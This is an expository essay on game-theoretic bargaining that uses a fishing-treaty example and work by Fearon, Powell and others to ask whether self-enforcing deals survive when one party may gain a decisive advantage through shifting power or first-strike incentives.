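# Whether deals hold when one party may gain a decisive advantage

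## What holds a deal together when nobody can enforce it

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide something they both want. One of its standing problems is whether two parties can keep sharing a yearly benefit when both know that one of them may soon be able to take all of it. Suppose two countries, party 1 and party 2, fish the same waters under a treaty that no court or police force can enforce. Party 1 lands a third of the catch each year and party 2 lands two-thirds. Both gain from the treaty, since without it they would be fighting over the waters. But both governments know that party 1 is building a navy, and that once the ships are ready it could keep party 2's boats out for good.

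Political scientists built most of the theory to explain wars between states, but little of it depends on the parties being states. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, long civil wars, and political parties that write rigid laws to constrain their successors.

### Promises without an enforcer

A deal is an agreed division of a benefit, plus any promises about conduct that go with it. A party defects when it breaks those terms for its own gain. If no outside authority can punish defection, the deal has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer keeping it to breaking it at every point. Telser (1987), *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes an arrangement in which the parties judge for themselves whether someone has cheated, nobody assesses damages, and the wronged party's only remedy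 is to end the deal. Telser (1980), an earlier article with the same title, gives the rule that a party stops keeping the deal if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

Present value depends on patience, which theorists measure with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next year's benefit relative to this year's. With δ = 0.9, a catch worth 1 every year forever has a total present value, B, of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Party 1's third of B is worth about 3.3 and party 2's two-thirds about 6.7.

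Telser's remedy, ending the deal, hurts a partner only if the partner still needs something the deal provides. A party has a decisive advantage when it can impose its terms because the others can no longer punish a breach enough to outweigh what the breach gains. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the extreme example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can credibly promise peace, and years of daily dealings would not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. The same problem arises even if party 2 survives, as long as it can no longer punish party 1 enough to deter a breach.

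Whether a promise is believable depends on whether the person who made it will want to keep it when the time comes. Game theorists build that test into the subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing at any point in the game, including points the players never reach. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, Mäler credits Reinhard Selten with the underlying idea of rejecting any prediction that rests on empty threats or promises. A threat is empty if the party that made it would not want to carry it out.

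The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example in which two players take turns. One path through the game would give the first player 4 and the second player 5, but the first player has the last move on that path and could use it to take 5, leaving the second player with −1. The second player foresees this and would end the game before that move. The first player foresees that in turn, so it chooses a different path at the outset, which gives it 0 and the second player 5. The first player ends up 4 worse off because the second player wouldn't believe a promise to stop at 4, and the second player is no better off. A rising party is in much the same position, since it may badly want to commit itself but have no way to do so.

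### The one-shot bargain

Leave the future aside for a moment and let the two parties divide a single benefit of size 1. They can agree on a split or they can fight. In the version that Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses, party 1 wins a fight with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d of the benefit. What each party can expect from a fight is its fighting value:

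M1 = p(1 − d)

M2 = (1 − p)(1 − d)

Suppose p = 0.3 and d = 0.2. Party 1's fighting value is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so it will accept any share of at least 0.24. Party 2's is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so it will accept any share of at least 0.56. Together they need 0.80 of the 1 available to keep them from fighting, which leaves a bargaining surplus of 0.20. Both sides do at least as well as they would by fighting if party 1 gets between 0.24 and 0.44, and this interval is the bargaining range. The fishing treaty gives party 1 a third, which is within the range.

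The surplus does not depend on p, because the two fighting values always add up to 1 − d, leaving d to share. If party 1's chance of winning were 0.9, the fighting values would be 0.72 and 0.08, and the surplus would still be 0.20. A lopsided balance of power therefore leaves as much room for a peaceful split as an even one, although the split is much worse for the weaker side.

Fearon reaches the same result with a fixed cost of fighting in place of a destroyed share. Two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. He needs three assumptions, none of which looks very demanding: there is some true probability of victory, neither side has a taste for gambling, and the parties can divide the thing at stake finely enough.

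### Why anyone fights

Fearon asks why parties ever fight if some peaceful split is always better for both sides, and he argues that several familiar explanations of war do not address this puzzle. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from using force, but not why they would choose a more destructive method over a less destructive one. A leader may expect the gains from a war to exceed the losses, but that doesn't explain the choice to fight either, because a settlement could deliver the same gains without the losses. Fear of a rising rival, as usually stated, is also insufficient. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has a strong reason to offer the other side enough to prevent an attack, and the explanation still has to show why it cannot.

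Fearon sets aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who start wars whose harm falls on other people, though he thinks both matter a great deal in practice. He asks what can go wrong between sensible parties who would suffer the harm themselves, and he finds two main answers.

One is private information, combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose party 1 believes that its chance of winning is 0.45, while party 2 believes that party 1's chance is only 0.15. Party 1 will hold out for 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and party 2 for 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. These demands add up to 1.04, but there is only 1 to share. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gets a better deal if the other thinks it is strong, so neither has much reason to believe what it hears. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while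 the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not convince the Russians, who had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side cannot make its promise believable. This can happen even when neither side has private information. Suppose the numbers are the same as before, but both parties know that party 1 wins with probability 0.45 if it strikes first and 0.15 if party 2 does. To give up the chance of a surprise attack, party 1 needs 0.36 and party 2 needs 0.68. These shares again add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so no split is self-enforcing. Many splits would still be better for both than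 an actual war, because only one of them can strike first, but the parties cannot trust each other to keep to them. More talk would not help, since there is nothing left to reveal. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every self-enforcing deal. He does not find leaders reasoning like this even in July 1914, and he thinks it more plausible that such advantages shrink the range of self-enforcing deals and so make other problems harder to solve.

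The one-shot model leaves out the commitment problem by assuming that the parties carry out whatever split they accept. Powell points out that, on this assumption, a fully informed party would always rather appease a dissatisfied rival than fight it. With p = 0.3, party 2 keeps 0.76 if it concedes 0.24, but can expect only 0.56 from a fight. It would be better off by the same 0.20 however much it had to concede. He thinks this gives a strange reading of 1939. As Britain grew surer of what Hitler wanted after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it became less willing to satisfy him.

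Long civil wars are also hard to explain with the informational account. In his later chapter, Powell cites figures showing that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more and a tenth last more than 25 years. By then, the fighters have usually learned how strong and how determined the other side is. Powell acknowledges that nobody has proved that private information cannot sustain a long war, and he calls the turn towards commitment problems a research "bet". Private information may well explain the start of many conflicts. Fearon raises a separate doubt about information on military strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because an opponent stood firm, although they often revise their view of how willing the opponent is to fight.

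Fearon also allows for a third explanation, that some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He finds it less convincing because parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. If the parties draw lots for an indivisible prize, with a 0.3 chance for party 1 and 0.7 for party 2, their expected payoffs are 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.24 and 0.56 from fighting. But whoever loses the draw gets nothing and could still fight, for an expected payoff of 0.24 (party 1) or 0.56 (party 2). On this view, there are two basic explanations for fighting between sensible parties. Powell's argument seems logically right, however often states would agree to draw lots.

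### Breaking, attacking and refusing

One party's coming advantage can ruin a deal in three ways that people often conflate. They differ in which party acts and when.

The most familiar problem is that the rising party breaks the deal once it has the advantage. Suppose the new navy raises party 1's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9. Fighting would now bring it 0.72 of the catch on average, compared with the third it gets under the treaty. But it probably will not have to fight, because party 2 would now get only 0.08 by fighting. Party 1 can therefore demand up to 0.92 and expect party 2 to give way. Even if party 2 has sworn to go to war over its two-thirds, that threat is no longer credible.

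A preventive attack comes earlier. The declining party uses force now to stop the adverse shift in power, even though the rising party may have kept every promise it made. The declining party fears the peace it will have to accept later, which in the example gives it 0.08 of the catch. Fearon stresses that it need not expect anyone to attack it later. It also doesn't have to think its rival is aggressive or be unsure of the rival's intentions. It only has to see that party 1, once stronger, will be able to get better terms and will have no reason to refuse them. Whether attacking is worthwhile depends on the size of the shift, and Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than the bargaining surplus.

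Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how costly fighting would resolve the commitment problem that caused it. The objection has merit, because in the simple models a war settles everything at once and leaves the winner permanently in control, which few real wars do.

The third possibility is that the parties never sign. Before 1914 Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that they endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it did not trust him to stop there. War followed, and Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to bind himself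 may have helped cause a conflict that both sides clearly wished to avoid.

Two parties may go without a treaty for years, even though each is confident that the other would keep it, because both are holding out for better terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) separates the problem of choosing among several workable deals from the problem of enforcing the chosen one. If the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier, because each has more to lose by cheating. But they will also have to live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

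This makes the problem harder to measure. Counting broken treaties would miss preventive attacks and deals that nobody dared to propose, and counting failed negotiations would include some that failed over ordinary haggling.

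## Why repeated dealing fails when one side can escape punishment

The two fishing countries have to deal with each other every season, and such repeated dealing is the usual reason to hope that treaties can hold without an enforcer. In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod and other political scientists argued that it lets states cooperate without a world government. As Fearon summarises their case, states that care enough about the future can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. For instance, two rivals might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's.

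### How retaliation sustains a deal

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In a simplified version of the treaty, each country either keeps to an equal quota (cooperates) or overfishes (defects). If both keep to the quota, each gets 3 that season. If both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single season, a country gets more by overfishing whatever the other does, so both overfish and get 1 each.

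Now let the seasons continue without end, and suppose both countries follow a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work through these same payoffs. Keeping the deal is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later season, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A breach therefore gains 2 once and loses 2 in every season after that, and neither side gains by it if

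δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So each party must value next season at least half as much as this one. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, that weight, δ, would have to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. The threat to retaliate is credible because, once both sides expect defection, neither can do better by cooperating alone.

The general result is the folk theorem. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin (2008) give for two players in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, sufficiently patient parties can sustain any feasible division that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. They may not end up with such a division, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, constructs a game in which repetition can leave the players with a worse outcome than they would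 reach in a single meeting.

The condition about what a party can guarantee itself matters most here. Ozdaglar proves that no equilibrium can give a party less than that amount. In the fishing game the amount is 1, because a country that always overfishes never gets less. The treaty's payoff of 3 is well above that.

### An advantage that arrives on a known date

Suppose party 1's navy will be ready at the start of season 11. From then on, party 1 can close the waters in any season, which gives it 4 and leaves party 2 with 0, whatever party 2 does. Party 1 will therefore not stay in a treaty that gives it only 3, however patient it is.

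If party 1 will close the waters every season from season 11, when its navy is ready, cooperation fails from season 1. In season 10, both governments know that nothing they do will affect what follows, so they act as if they were meeting only once, and both overfish. In season 9, they know that both will overfish in season 10 anyway, so neither can be rewarded for restraint or punished for cheating, and both overfish again. The same reasoning applies to season 8 and so on back to season 1. Each country therefore gets 1 a season for ten seasons instead of the 3 it could have had.

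Party 2 will never have a navy, but it cheats as well because after season 10 it has nothing left to lose. Party 1 also ends up worse off than if it could have promised to behave until the ships were ready. Ozdaglar gives the general rule that if a game has only one equilibrium when played once, repeating it a fixed number of times produces that same outcome in every round.

The argument depends heavily on there being only one possible outcome after season 11. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat any long relationship as a run of ordinary rounds followed by an end-game. They show that cooperation in the ordinary rounds can survive if the end-game has several equilibria, including some that are bad enough for each party to be used as punishment.

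The fishing treaty can meet that condition if the parties are willing to accept an unequal deal later. Suppose that from season 11 onwards they draw lots each season. With a chance of three in four, party 1 overfishes while party 2 keeps to its quota, and otherwise both keep to their quotas. Party 1 averages 4.5, which is more than the 4 it could take by force, and party 2 averages 0.75, which is more than the 0 it would then be left with. If anyone cheats, before or after season 11, party 1 closes the waters for good. With δ = 0.9, party 1 would then lose an expected 4.5 in present value and party 2 an expected 6.75, while neither can gain more than 2 by cheating. The equal treaty can therefore last through season 10, followed by the unequal deal. It unravels from a known date only if the stronger side will simply take what it can, perhaps because it wants the waters outright or because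 the two governments cannot agree on the terms of the unequal deal.

Fearon also attaches little practical importance to unravelling, because small changes in the assumptions can undo it. For example, the parties may not share exact knowledge of which round is the last.

### An advantage that might arrive at any time

Suppose instead that nobody knows when the navy will be ready. At the end of each season there is a chance λ that it will be ready for the next one, and neither party can change that chance. Once it is ready, party 1 again gets 4 every season and party 2 gets 0.

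Those later payoffs are the same whether or not anyone has cheated, so they drop out of the comparison. A breach today still gains 2. It costs 2 in each later season that arrives before the navy does. The chance that the navy is still not ready next season is 1 − λ, the season after that (1 − λ)², and so on. The loss in the next season therefore has a weight of δ(1 − λ) instead of δ, and the condition for cooperation becomes

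δ(1 − λ) ≥ 0.5

With δ = 0.9, 1 − λ must be at least 0.556, so cooperation can last until the advantage arrives if λ is no more than about 0.44. At that limit, the average wait for the navy is about two and a quarter seasons. The treaty can survive even though the navy will probably arrive within three seasons, because neither side ever knows that a season is the last. If the navy were certain to arrive in ten seasons, the treaty could collapse immediately. Some experiments also end at random, and Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found less opportunism when another round was more likely.

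These numbers illustrate the logic and do not estimate any real risk. If a lone defector gets 10, the largest λ that cooperation can survive with δ = 0.9 falls from 0.44 to about 0.14. With the original payoffs, even parties who value the future as much as the present cannot sustain the treaty if λ is above 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that each side sees a breach before the next season, that party 2 does not attack while it is still stronger, and that party 1 has no private warning that the navy is nearly ready. With one season's warning, party 1 would again know the last date and would overfish that season without fear of punishment.

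A constant λ may be the least realistic of the assumptions, since a navy under construction usually gets closer to completion. Benoît and Krishna examine games in which the chance of another round declines over time, which is equivalent to a rising λ. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a party that cooperates alone loses 3. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls gradually towards one half. The parties can cooperate indefinitely if a lone defector gets 4, but they cannot cooperate even in the first round if it gets 5. Cooperation then requires at least a 0.6 chance of another round, and both sides can foresee that the chance will eventually fall below that level and stay there. Cooperation unravels backwards from that point, even though the game has no fixed end. In the fishing game, cooperation likewise fails from the first season if both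 sides know that λ will rise towards certainty.

### When cheating brings the advantage closer

The analysis changes if party 1 can get the navy sooner by breaking the treaty. Suppose the extra catch pays for the shipyard. If party 1 overfishes in a season, the navy is ready for the next season with probability μ, which is higher than λ. The payoffs after the navy arrives no longer cancel out when party 1 compares cheating with complying, because cheating affects how soon it starts to collect them.

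Take δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, which satisfied the earlier condition with plenty to spare. An available navy is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 to party 1. If V is the value to party 1 of keeping the treaty until then,

V = 3 + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1 × 40)

which gives V ≈ 34.7. If cheating does not speed up the navy, a breach followed by mutual overfishing is worth only about 28.2. But the value of a breach rises with μ, and it overtakes V when μ is about 0.25. Retaliation has not become any milder. It just has less time to work before party 1 escapes it.

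In this setting, more patience can make party 1 less trustworthy. If μ is 0.23, party 1 keeps the treaty with δ = 0.9 but breaks it with δ = 0.99, because it then gives almost full weight to all the seasons in which it will control the waters. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of conflict over time. In their model, the waste from conflict grows as the parties value the future more, as conflict becomes more effective, and as resources can grow faster. The standard advice to lengthen the relationship and make the parties care more about the future may therefore make a breach more likely when it would help one of them win.

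### Why a long future can delay agreement

A longer future makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to agree on, even without any shift in power. Fearon derives this from a model in which two states first choose between two possible deals and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen one. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. While they argue, both go without the benefits of an agreement, and the first to give in gets the deal it likes less.

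In the second stage, the deal is also easier to enforce when the parties can detect cheating sooner, gain less from it and would be worse off without the deal. Between equally powerful states, lopsided terms are harder to enforce than even ones because the side with the worse share has more reason to break them.

In the first stage, a patient state holds out longer because the terms will last and because it minds the delay less. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is a year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63 per cent. If leaders discounted the future by only 5 per cent a year, his formula would give an average delay of two years and about a 39 per cent chance of agreement within the first year.

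The result is less secure when the states can choose among many compromises. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory does not settle that case. In models with a free choice of offers, fully informed sides usually agree immediately. When the sides have private information, some equilibria have long delays and others do not. His evidence is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the result. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired.

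Fearon also finds that states settle sooner if the benefits of cooperation will last for a shorter time. An approaching advantage should therefore give both parties less reason to haggle over the terms, but also less reason to keep them. If they expect no deal to hold, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. Fearon uses this to explain why studies of negotiations, which mostly look at talks that took place, so rarely find that fear of cheating was the obstacle.

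### Whether outsiders can do the punishing

Party 1's reputation can matter even after party 2 has lost the power to hit back, because other countries that trade with party 1 may stop trusting a government that cheats. Once the navy is ready, party 1's most profitable breach is to overfish for one season while party 2 keeps to its quota, which earns 5, and then to close the waters, which earns 4 a season. Compared with keeping the treaty, this gains 2 at once and 1 in every later season, which is worth 11 in present value with δ = 0.9. If outsiders respond from the following season, they must reduce party 1's payoff by at least 11/9, or about 1.2, each season for as long as it keeps the waters closed. If they can and will do that, the equal treaty survives the navy's arrival, and knowing the arrival date in advance no longer unravels it.

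It is less certain that outsiders will punish party 1. Cutting off a rich trading partner is expensive, and Ozdaglar shows how this can undermine a threat. In her example, one player can hold a cheat to 0 in every later round, but only by losing 100 a round itself, so it would be strange to expect the player to go through with it. Outsiders may also see little reason to punish. If a neighbour can still retaliate against party 1, its own treaty with party 1 is as safe as before, and it learns from party 2's fate mainly how party 1 treats countries that cannot retaliate. Neighbours that expect to be next have the most to fear, but they may be the least able to hurt party 1.

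Condemnation by outsiders will not change party 1's choice if it does party 1 no harm. A trade boycott can work if party 1 depends on the trade, but not if its navy can force the ports open. If outsiders together can still make party 1 lose more than it gains from a breach, party 1 does not have a decisive advantage, even though it can escape party 2's punishment. If they cannot, party 1's concern for its reputation will not protect party 2.

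## How large a shift in power breaks a deal

In the calculations so far, party 2 waited while party 1 built its navy. But party 2 is stronger until the ships are ready, and it can attack before then. Whether it does so depends on what party 1 can offer it not to attack, and on how much of that offer party 1 will still have reason to honour once it is strong.

Powell states this as an exact condition. Either party can use force at any time to secure an expected share of all future benefits, and the share each could secure changes over time.

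### The most a rising party can promise

A fight now permanently settles who owns the waters, so we multiply the fighting values from the one-shot bargain by B, which is 10 when δ = 0.9. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, party 1 can expect 2.4 from a fight and party 2 can expect 5.6. The remaining 2 is the bargaining surplus.

Party 1 is weak today and wants to avoid a fight, so it has to offer party 2 a stream of benefits worth at least 5.6. It can hand over this season's entire catch, worth 1, and party 2 does not have to trust it for that. Everything else has to come from later seasons. From next season, party 1 will be able to secure M1(t+1) by force, and it will never settle for less, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. That leaves at most B − M1(t+1) for party 2, which a party looking ahead from today multiplies by δ. The most that party 1 can credibly offer is

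1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

and party 2 fights if this is less than M2(t). Because B consists of this season's catch plus the discounted value of the same stream starting next season, 1 + δB is equal to B. The condition for a fight can therefore be written as

M2(t) + δM1(t+1) > B

Party 2's claim reflects its strength today and party 1's claim reflects its strength next season. The deal fails when the two claims add up to more than there is to share. Subtracting M1(t) from both sides gives Powell's version:

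δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side is the growth in party 1's fighting value, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. A deal fails when the growth is larger than the surplus.

Suppose party 1's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8 next season. Its fighting value will then be 6.4, so party 2 can expect at most 3.6 from then on. Even if party 1 gives up the whole catch this season, its offer is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 to party 2. Party 2 attacks because it expects 5.6 from fighting now. Both sides would have done better if the existing treaty could have lasted, since it is worth about 3.3 to party 1 and 6.7 to party 2.

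If the chance rises only to 0.5, party 1 can offer up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and a deal is possible. The old terms would not last, because party 1 will not accept a stream worth 3.3 when it can get 4 by force. But the parties could keep the present split for one more season and then give party 1 two-fifths of the catch. That would be worth about 3.9 to party 1 and 6.1 to party 2, more than either can expect from a fight.

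The deal breaks if party 1's chance rises by more than about 0.31, from 0.3 to above 0.61. The navy in the first example would have raised it by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9, which is almost twice that threshold.

A better negotiating procedure would not make the deal hold. Powell proved in 2004 that, for a broad class of bargaining games, every equilibrium involves some wasteful use of force if the condition holds at some point along every peaceful path.

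### Why patience makes it worse

With the fighting values written out, the smallest rise in party 1's chance of winning that breaks every possible deal is

Δ = [d/(1 − d) + p(1 − δ)]/δ

The threshold is 0.31 when δ = 0.9, as found above, and 0.49 when δ = 0.7. When δ = 0.5 it is 0.8, but a shift that large cannot happen because a chance of 0.3 can rise by at most 0.7. As δ approaches 1, the threshold falls to d/(1 − d), or 0.25.

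This reverses the usual lesson of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that patience makes cooperation easier. This season's catch is the only compensation party 2 can receive without trusting party 1. It makes up half the discounted value of all catches when δ is 0.5, a tenth when δ is 0.9 and a hundredth when δ is 0.99. The more patient the parties are, the more of party 2's compensation must be promised from later seasons, when party 1 will be strong.

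Part of the problem is therefore a shortage of ready money. In his later chapter, Powell calls this a kind of liquidity constraint and notes that credit or foreign aid would ease it. When party 1's chance is about to rise to 0.8, its best offer is 1.36 too low. If it could borrow 1.36 and pay it to party 2 immediately, party 2 would have no reason to attack. Party 1 would still expect 4.4 after subtracting the debt, compared with 2.4 from a fight. But the lender has to believe party 1 will repay once it is strong.

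A bad season can also break a deal that would have survived a normal one. Suppose party 1's chance will rise to 0.6, just below the threshold. In a normal season, party 1 can offer up to 5.68, slightly more than party 2's fighting value of 5.6. If storms halve this season's catch, the best offer drops to 5.18, but party 2's fighting value drops only to 5.32. The parties now fight, even though the shift in power is the same.

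Powell finds this pattern in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups. A government of the poor wants to buy off a rich elite that can mount a coup with little loss during a slump. Cutting the elite's taxes to zero this year may not be enough, and the elite knows that any promise of low taxes will lapse once the economy recovers and its members can no longer threaten a coup.

### Whether shifts this large are plausible

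Powell concedes that a shift bigger than the whole bargaining surplus may look suspiciously large, because a party's power depends partly on its own choices. If party 2 sees the other party building a shipyard, it can spend more on its own fleet and offset at least part of the shift. Most of the models he reviews leave out this response and take the shift as given.

He does suggest some possible sources of large, sudden shifts. In a legislature run by majority rule, a change of a few seats can transfer control from one party to the other. With three players, one can change sides and transform the balance between the other two. He finds the source of rapid shifts much less clear where institutions are weak, which is also where parties are most likely to settle disputes by force.

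However, smaller shifts can be enough if party 1 will also have the upper hand in the later haggling. The threshold of 0.31 assumes the most generous deal party 1 could ever keep, in which it takes only its bare fighting value once it is strong and leaves the entire surplus to party 2. A party that can dictate terms has no reason to be so generous. Powell also analyses a game in which the rising side makes every offer and the other side can only accept or fight. Party 2 then expects no more than its own fighting value from next season on, so it attacks if

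M2(t) > 1 + δM2(t+1)

In the fishing example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves party 2 with a fighting value of 4 next season. The best offer falls from 6.4 to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so party 2 attacks. A rise of just over 0.06 would be enough to make it attack. No bargaining arrangement can survive a rise above 0.31, but between 0.06 and 0.31 the outcome depends on how the parties will divide the surplus after the shift. Deals with a party heading for a decisive advantage are therefore harder to sustain, because that party will probably be the one making the offers.

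### Advantages from striking first

A deal can fail in the same way even if neither side is building anything. Let f be the change in party 1's odds from striking first, so that it wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if party 2 does. If party 2 holds back, it gives party 1 the chance to strike first, and party 1's odds improve by 2f. Powell treats this as a shift in power like any other. For very patient parties, his condition then becomes

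2f(1 − d) > d

With d = 0.2, bargaining breaks down when f is above 0.125. That puts the gap between striking first and striking second, 2f, above 0.25, the same limit as for a growing navy.

In the earlier example of a surprise attack, party 1 won with probability 0.45 or 0.15 depending on who struck first, so f = 0.15. With δ = 0.9, party 2's fighting value is 0.85 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.8 while it can still strike first. If party 2 waits, party 1 can secure 3.6 by attacking next season, so party 1 can offer at most 1 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.76. The deal fails because this is 0.04 less than party 2's fighting value. With a slightly smaller advantage from surprise, a deal would have been possible.

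This kind of shift takes effect as soon as one side decides to keep talking, and either side can suffer it. A treaty that slowed shipbuilding would not affect it. Stationing the fleets where neither could catch the other unprepared would help more.

### Costly defences and divided governments

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. The models above assume that war destroys some of the benefits but that keeping the peace requires no spending. In practice, each side may have to pay for a fleet every season to deter the other, and a country that won a war could stop paying. If the parties are very patient, at least one of them prefers to attack when war would destroy a smaller share of the benefits than the two together spend on deterrence. With d = 0.2, this condition is met if the two navies together cost a quarter of the catch. If a side can gain a further edge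 by arming for an attack, even cheaper navies could lead to war.

Powell's example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would push the country into either war or dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment.

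A shift in power inside one country can also prevent a deal between two. Suppose two factions compete to govern party 2, and whichever is in office must leave a fifth of the country's income to the other. The governing faction has an even chance of staying in office if it settles with party 1, but a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. If a settlement gives party 2 a share x of a single benefit of size 1, the governing faction can expect 0.5x from settling and about 0.41 from war. It will therefore insist on a share of at least 0.83, whereas a united party 2 would have settled for 0.56. Party 1 will not accept less than 0.24, so the two demands total 1.07, which is more than the whole benefit.

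Both factions would gain if the one out of office could believably promise not to exploit a later return to power. In Powell's account, the factions go to war abroad because they cannot make believable promises to each other.

### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares one season with the next. If party 1's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 over five seasons, each step is only 0.1, far below the threshold. Leventoğlu and Slantchev set out the usual view that a shift has to be rapid to cause a war, because in a gradual shift the rising side can extract a series of small concessions, none of which the declining side finds worth fighting over.

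Krainin (2015) challenges this view. He derives a condition under which relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause a preventive war, and finds that the war may come only after a delay. He uses these results to connect the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older school that traces major wars to long-run changes in states' relative strength.

The fishing example shows how a slow shift can have this effect. Suppose peace lasts until party 1's rise is complete, n seasons from now. Party 1 will then insist on at least M1(t+n). Even if it hands over every catch until then, party 2 can get no more than

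B − δⁿM1(t+n)

in total. If party 2 can get more than this by attacking today, the peace cannot last until the rise is complete, however gradually the parties adjust the terms.

With δ = 0.9 and a five-season rise to 0.8, party 2 could get up to 10 − 0.59 × 6.4 = 6.2 by staying at peace and 5.6 by attacking, so a deal is possible. With δ = 0.99, the stakes are ten times as large. An attack is then worth 56 to party 2, but peace is worth at most 100 − 0.95 × 64 = 39, so there will be a war even though no single step is large enough to cause one.

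The same calculation gives the slowest rise that still rules out a lasting peace:

| Discount factor (δ) | Smallest one-season rise that breaks every deal | Longest time over which a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 still does so |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 1 season |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 3 seasons |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 7 seasons |
| 0.99 | 0.26 | 37 seasons |

Whether a shift is slow enough to be safe depends heavily on how patient leaders are. Leaders who discount the future by 5 or 10 per cent a year, as in Fearon's examples of delayed agreement, could accept a rise that took a decade. Only very patient leaders would fight over a change that took a generation. Krainin's point seems right in principle, but slow shifts matter most for governments that plan much further ahead than many do.

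Delaying the attack can also be rational. Suppose δ is 0.99 and the first ships are still three seasons away. Attacking now is worth 56 to party 2. Keeping its two-thirds of the catch for another season and then attacking at the same odds is worth 0.67 + 0.99 × 56, or about 56.1, so party 2 does better to wait until the shift is about to begin. A treaty that has lasted for years may therefore collapse over a change that both sides foresaw when they signed it.

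### How such a war could end

Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that these models do not show how fighting solves the commitment problem. Their objection applies to most real wars, since by their count 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory for one side. If two states can make peace while the threatening shift is still to come, it is hard to see how the shift could have forced them to fight. Gartzke, another political scientist, had concluded that any account of war between rational parties must include private information.

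They reply with a model in which war is a series of battles between two fully informed sides. Before each battle, the sides can agree on how to divide everything they own, including the disputed prize. Either can then attack anyway, using whatever the agreement has just given it. Each side loses a fixed amount in every battle, and one side may collapse, leaving the survivor with whatever remains. A side that attacks while the other holds back runs no risk of collapse in that battle, so a surprise attack temporarily shifts power toward the attacker.

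In one worked example, each side starts with 30 units and the prize is worth 12, which makes 72 in all. Both sides lose 1 unit in each battle, and there is an 18 per cent chance that one of them collapses. If both survive 12 battles, they make peace. By then they have destroyed 24 units, twice the value of the prize, and an equal split of the remaining 48 leaves each with 24. Either side would have had 30 if it had given up the prize at the start and the other had then left it alone.

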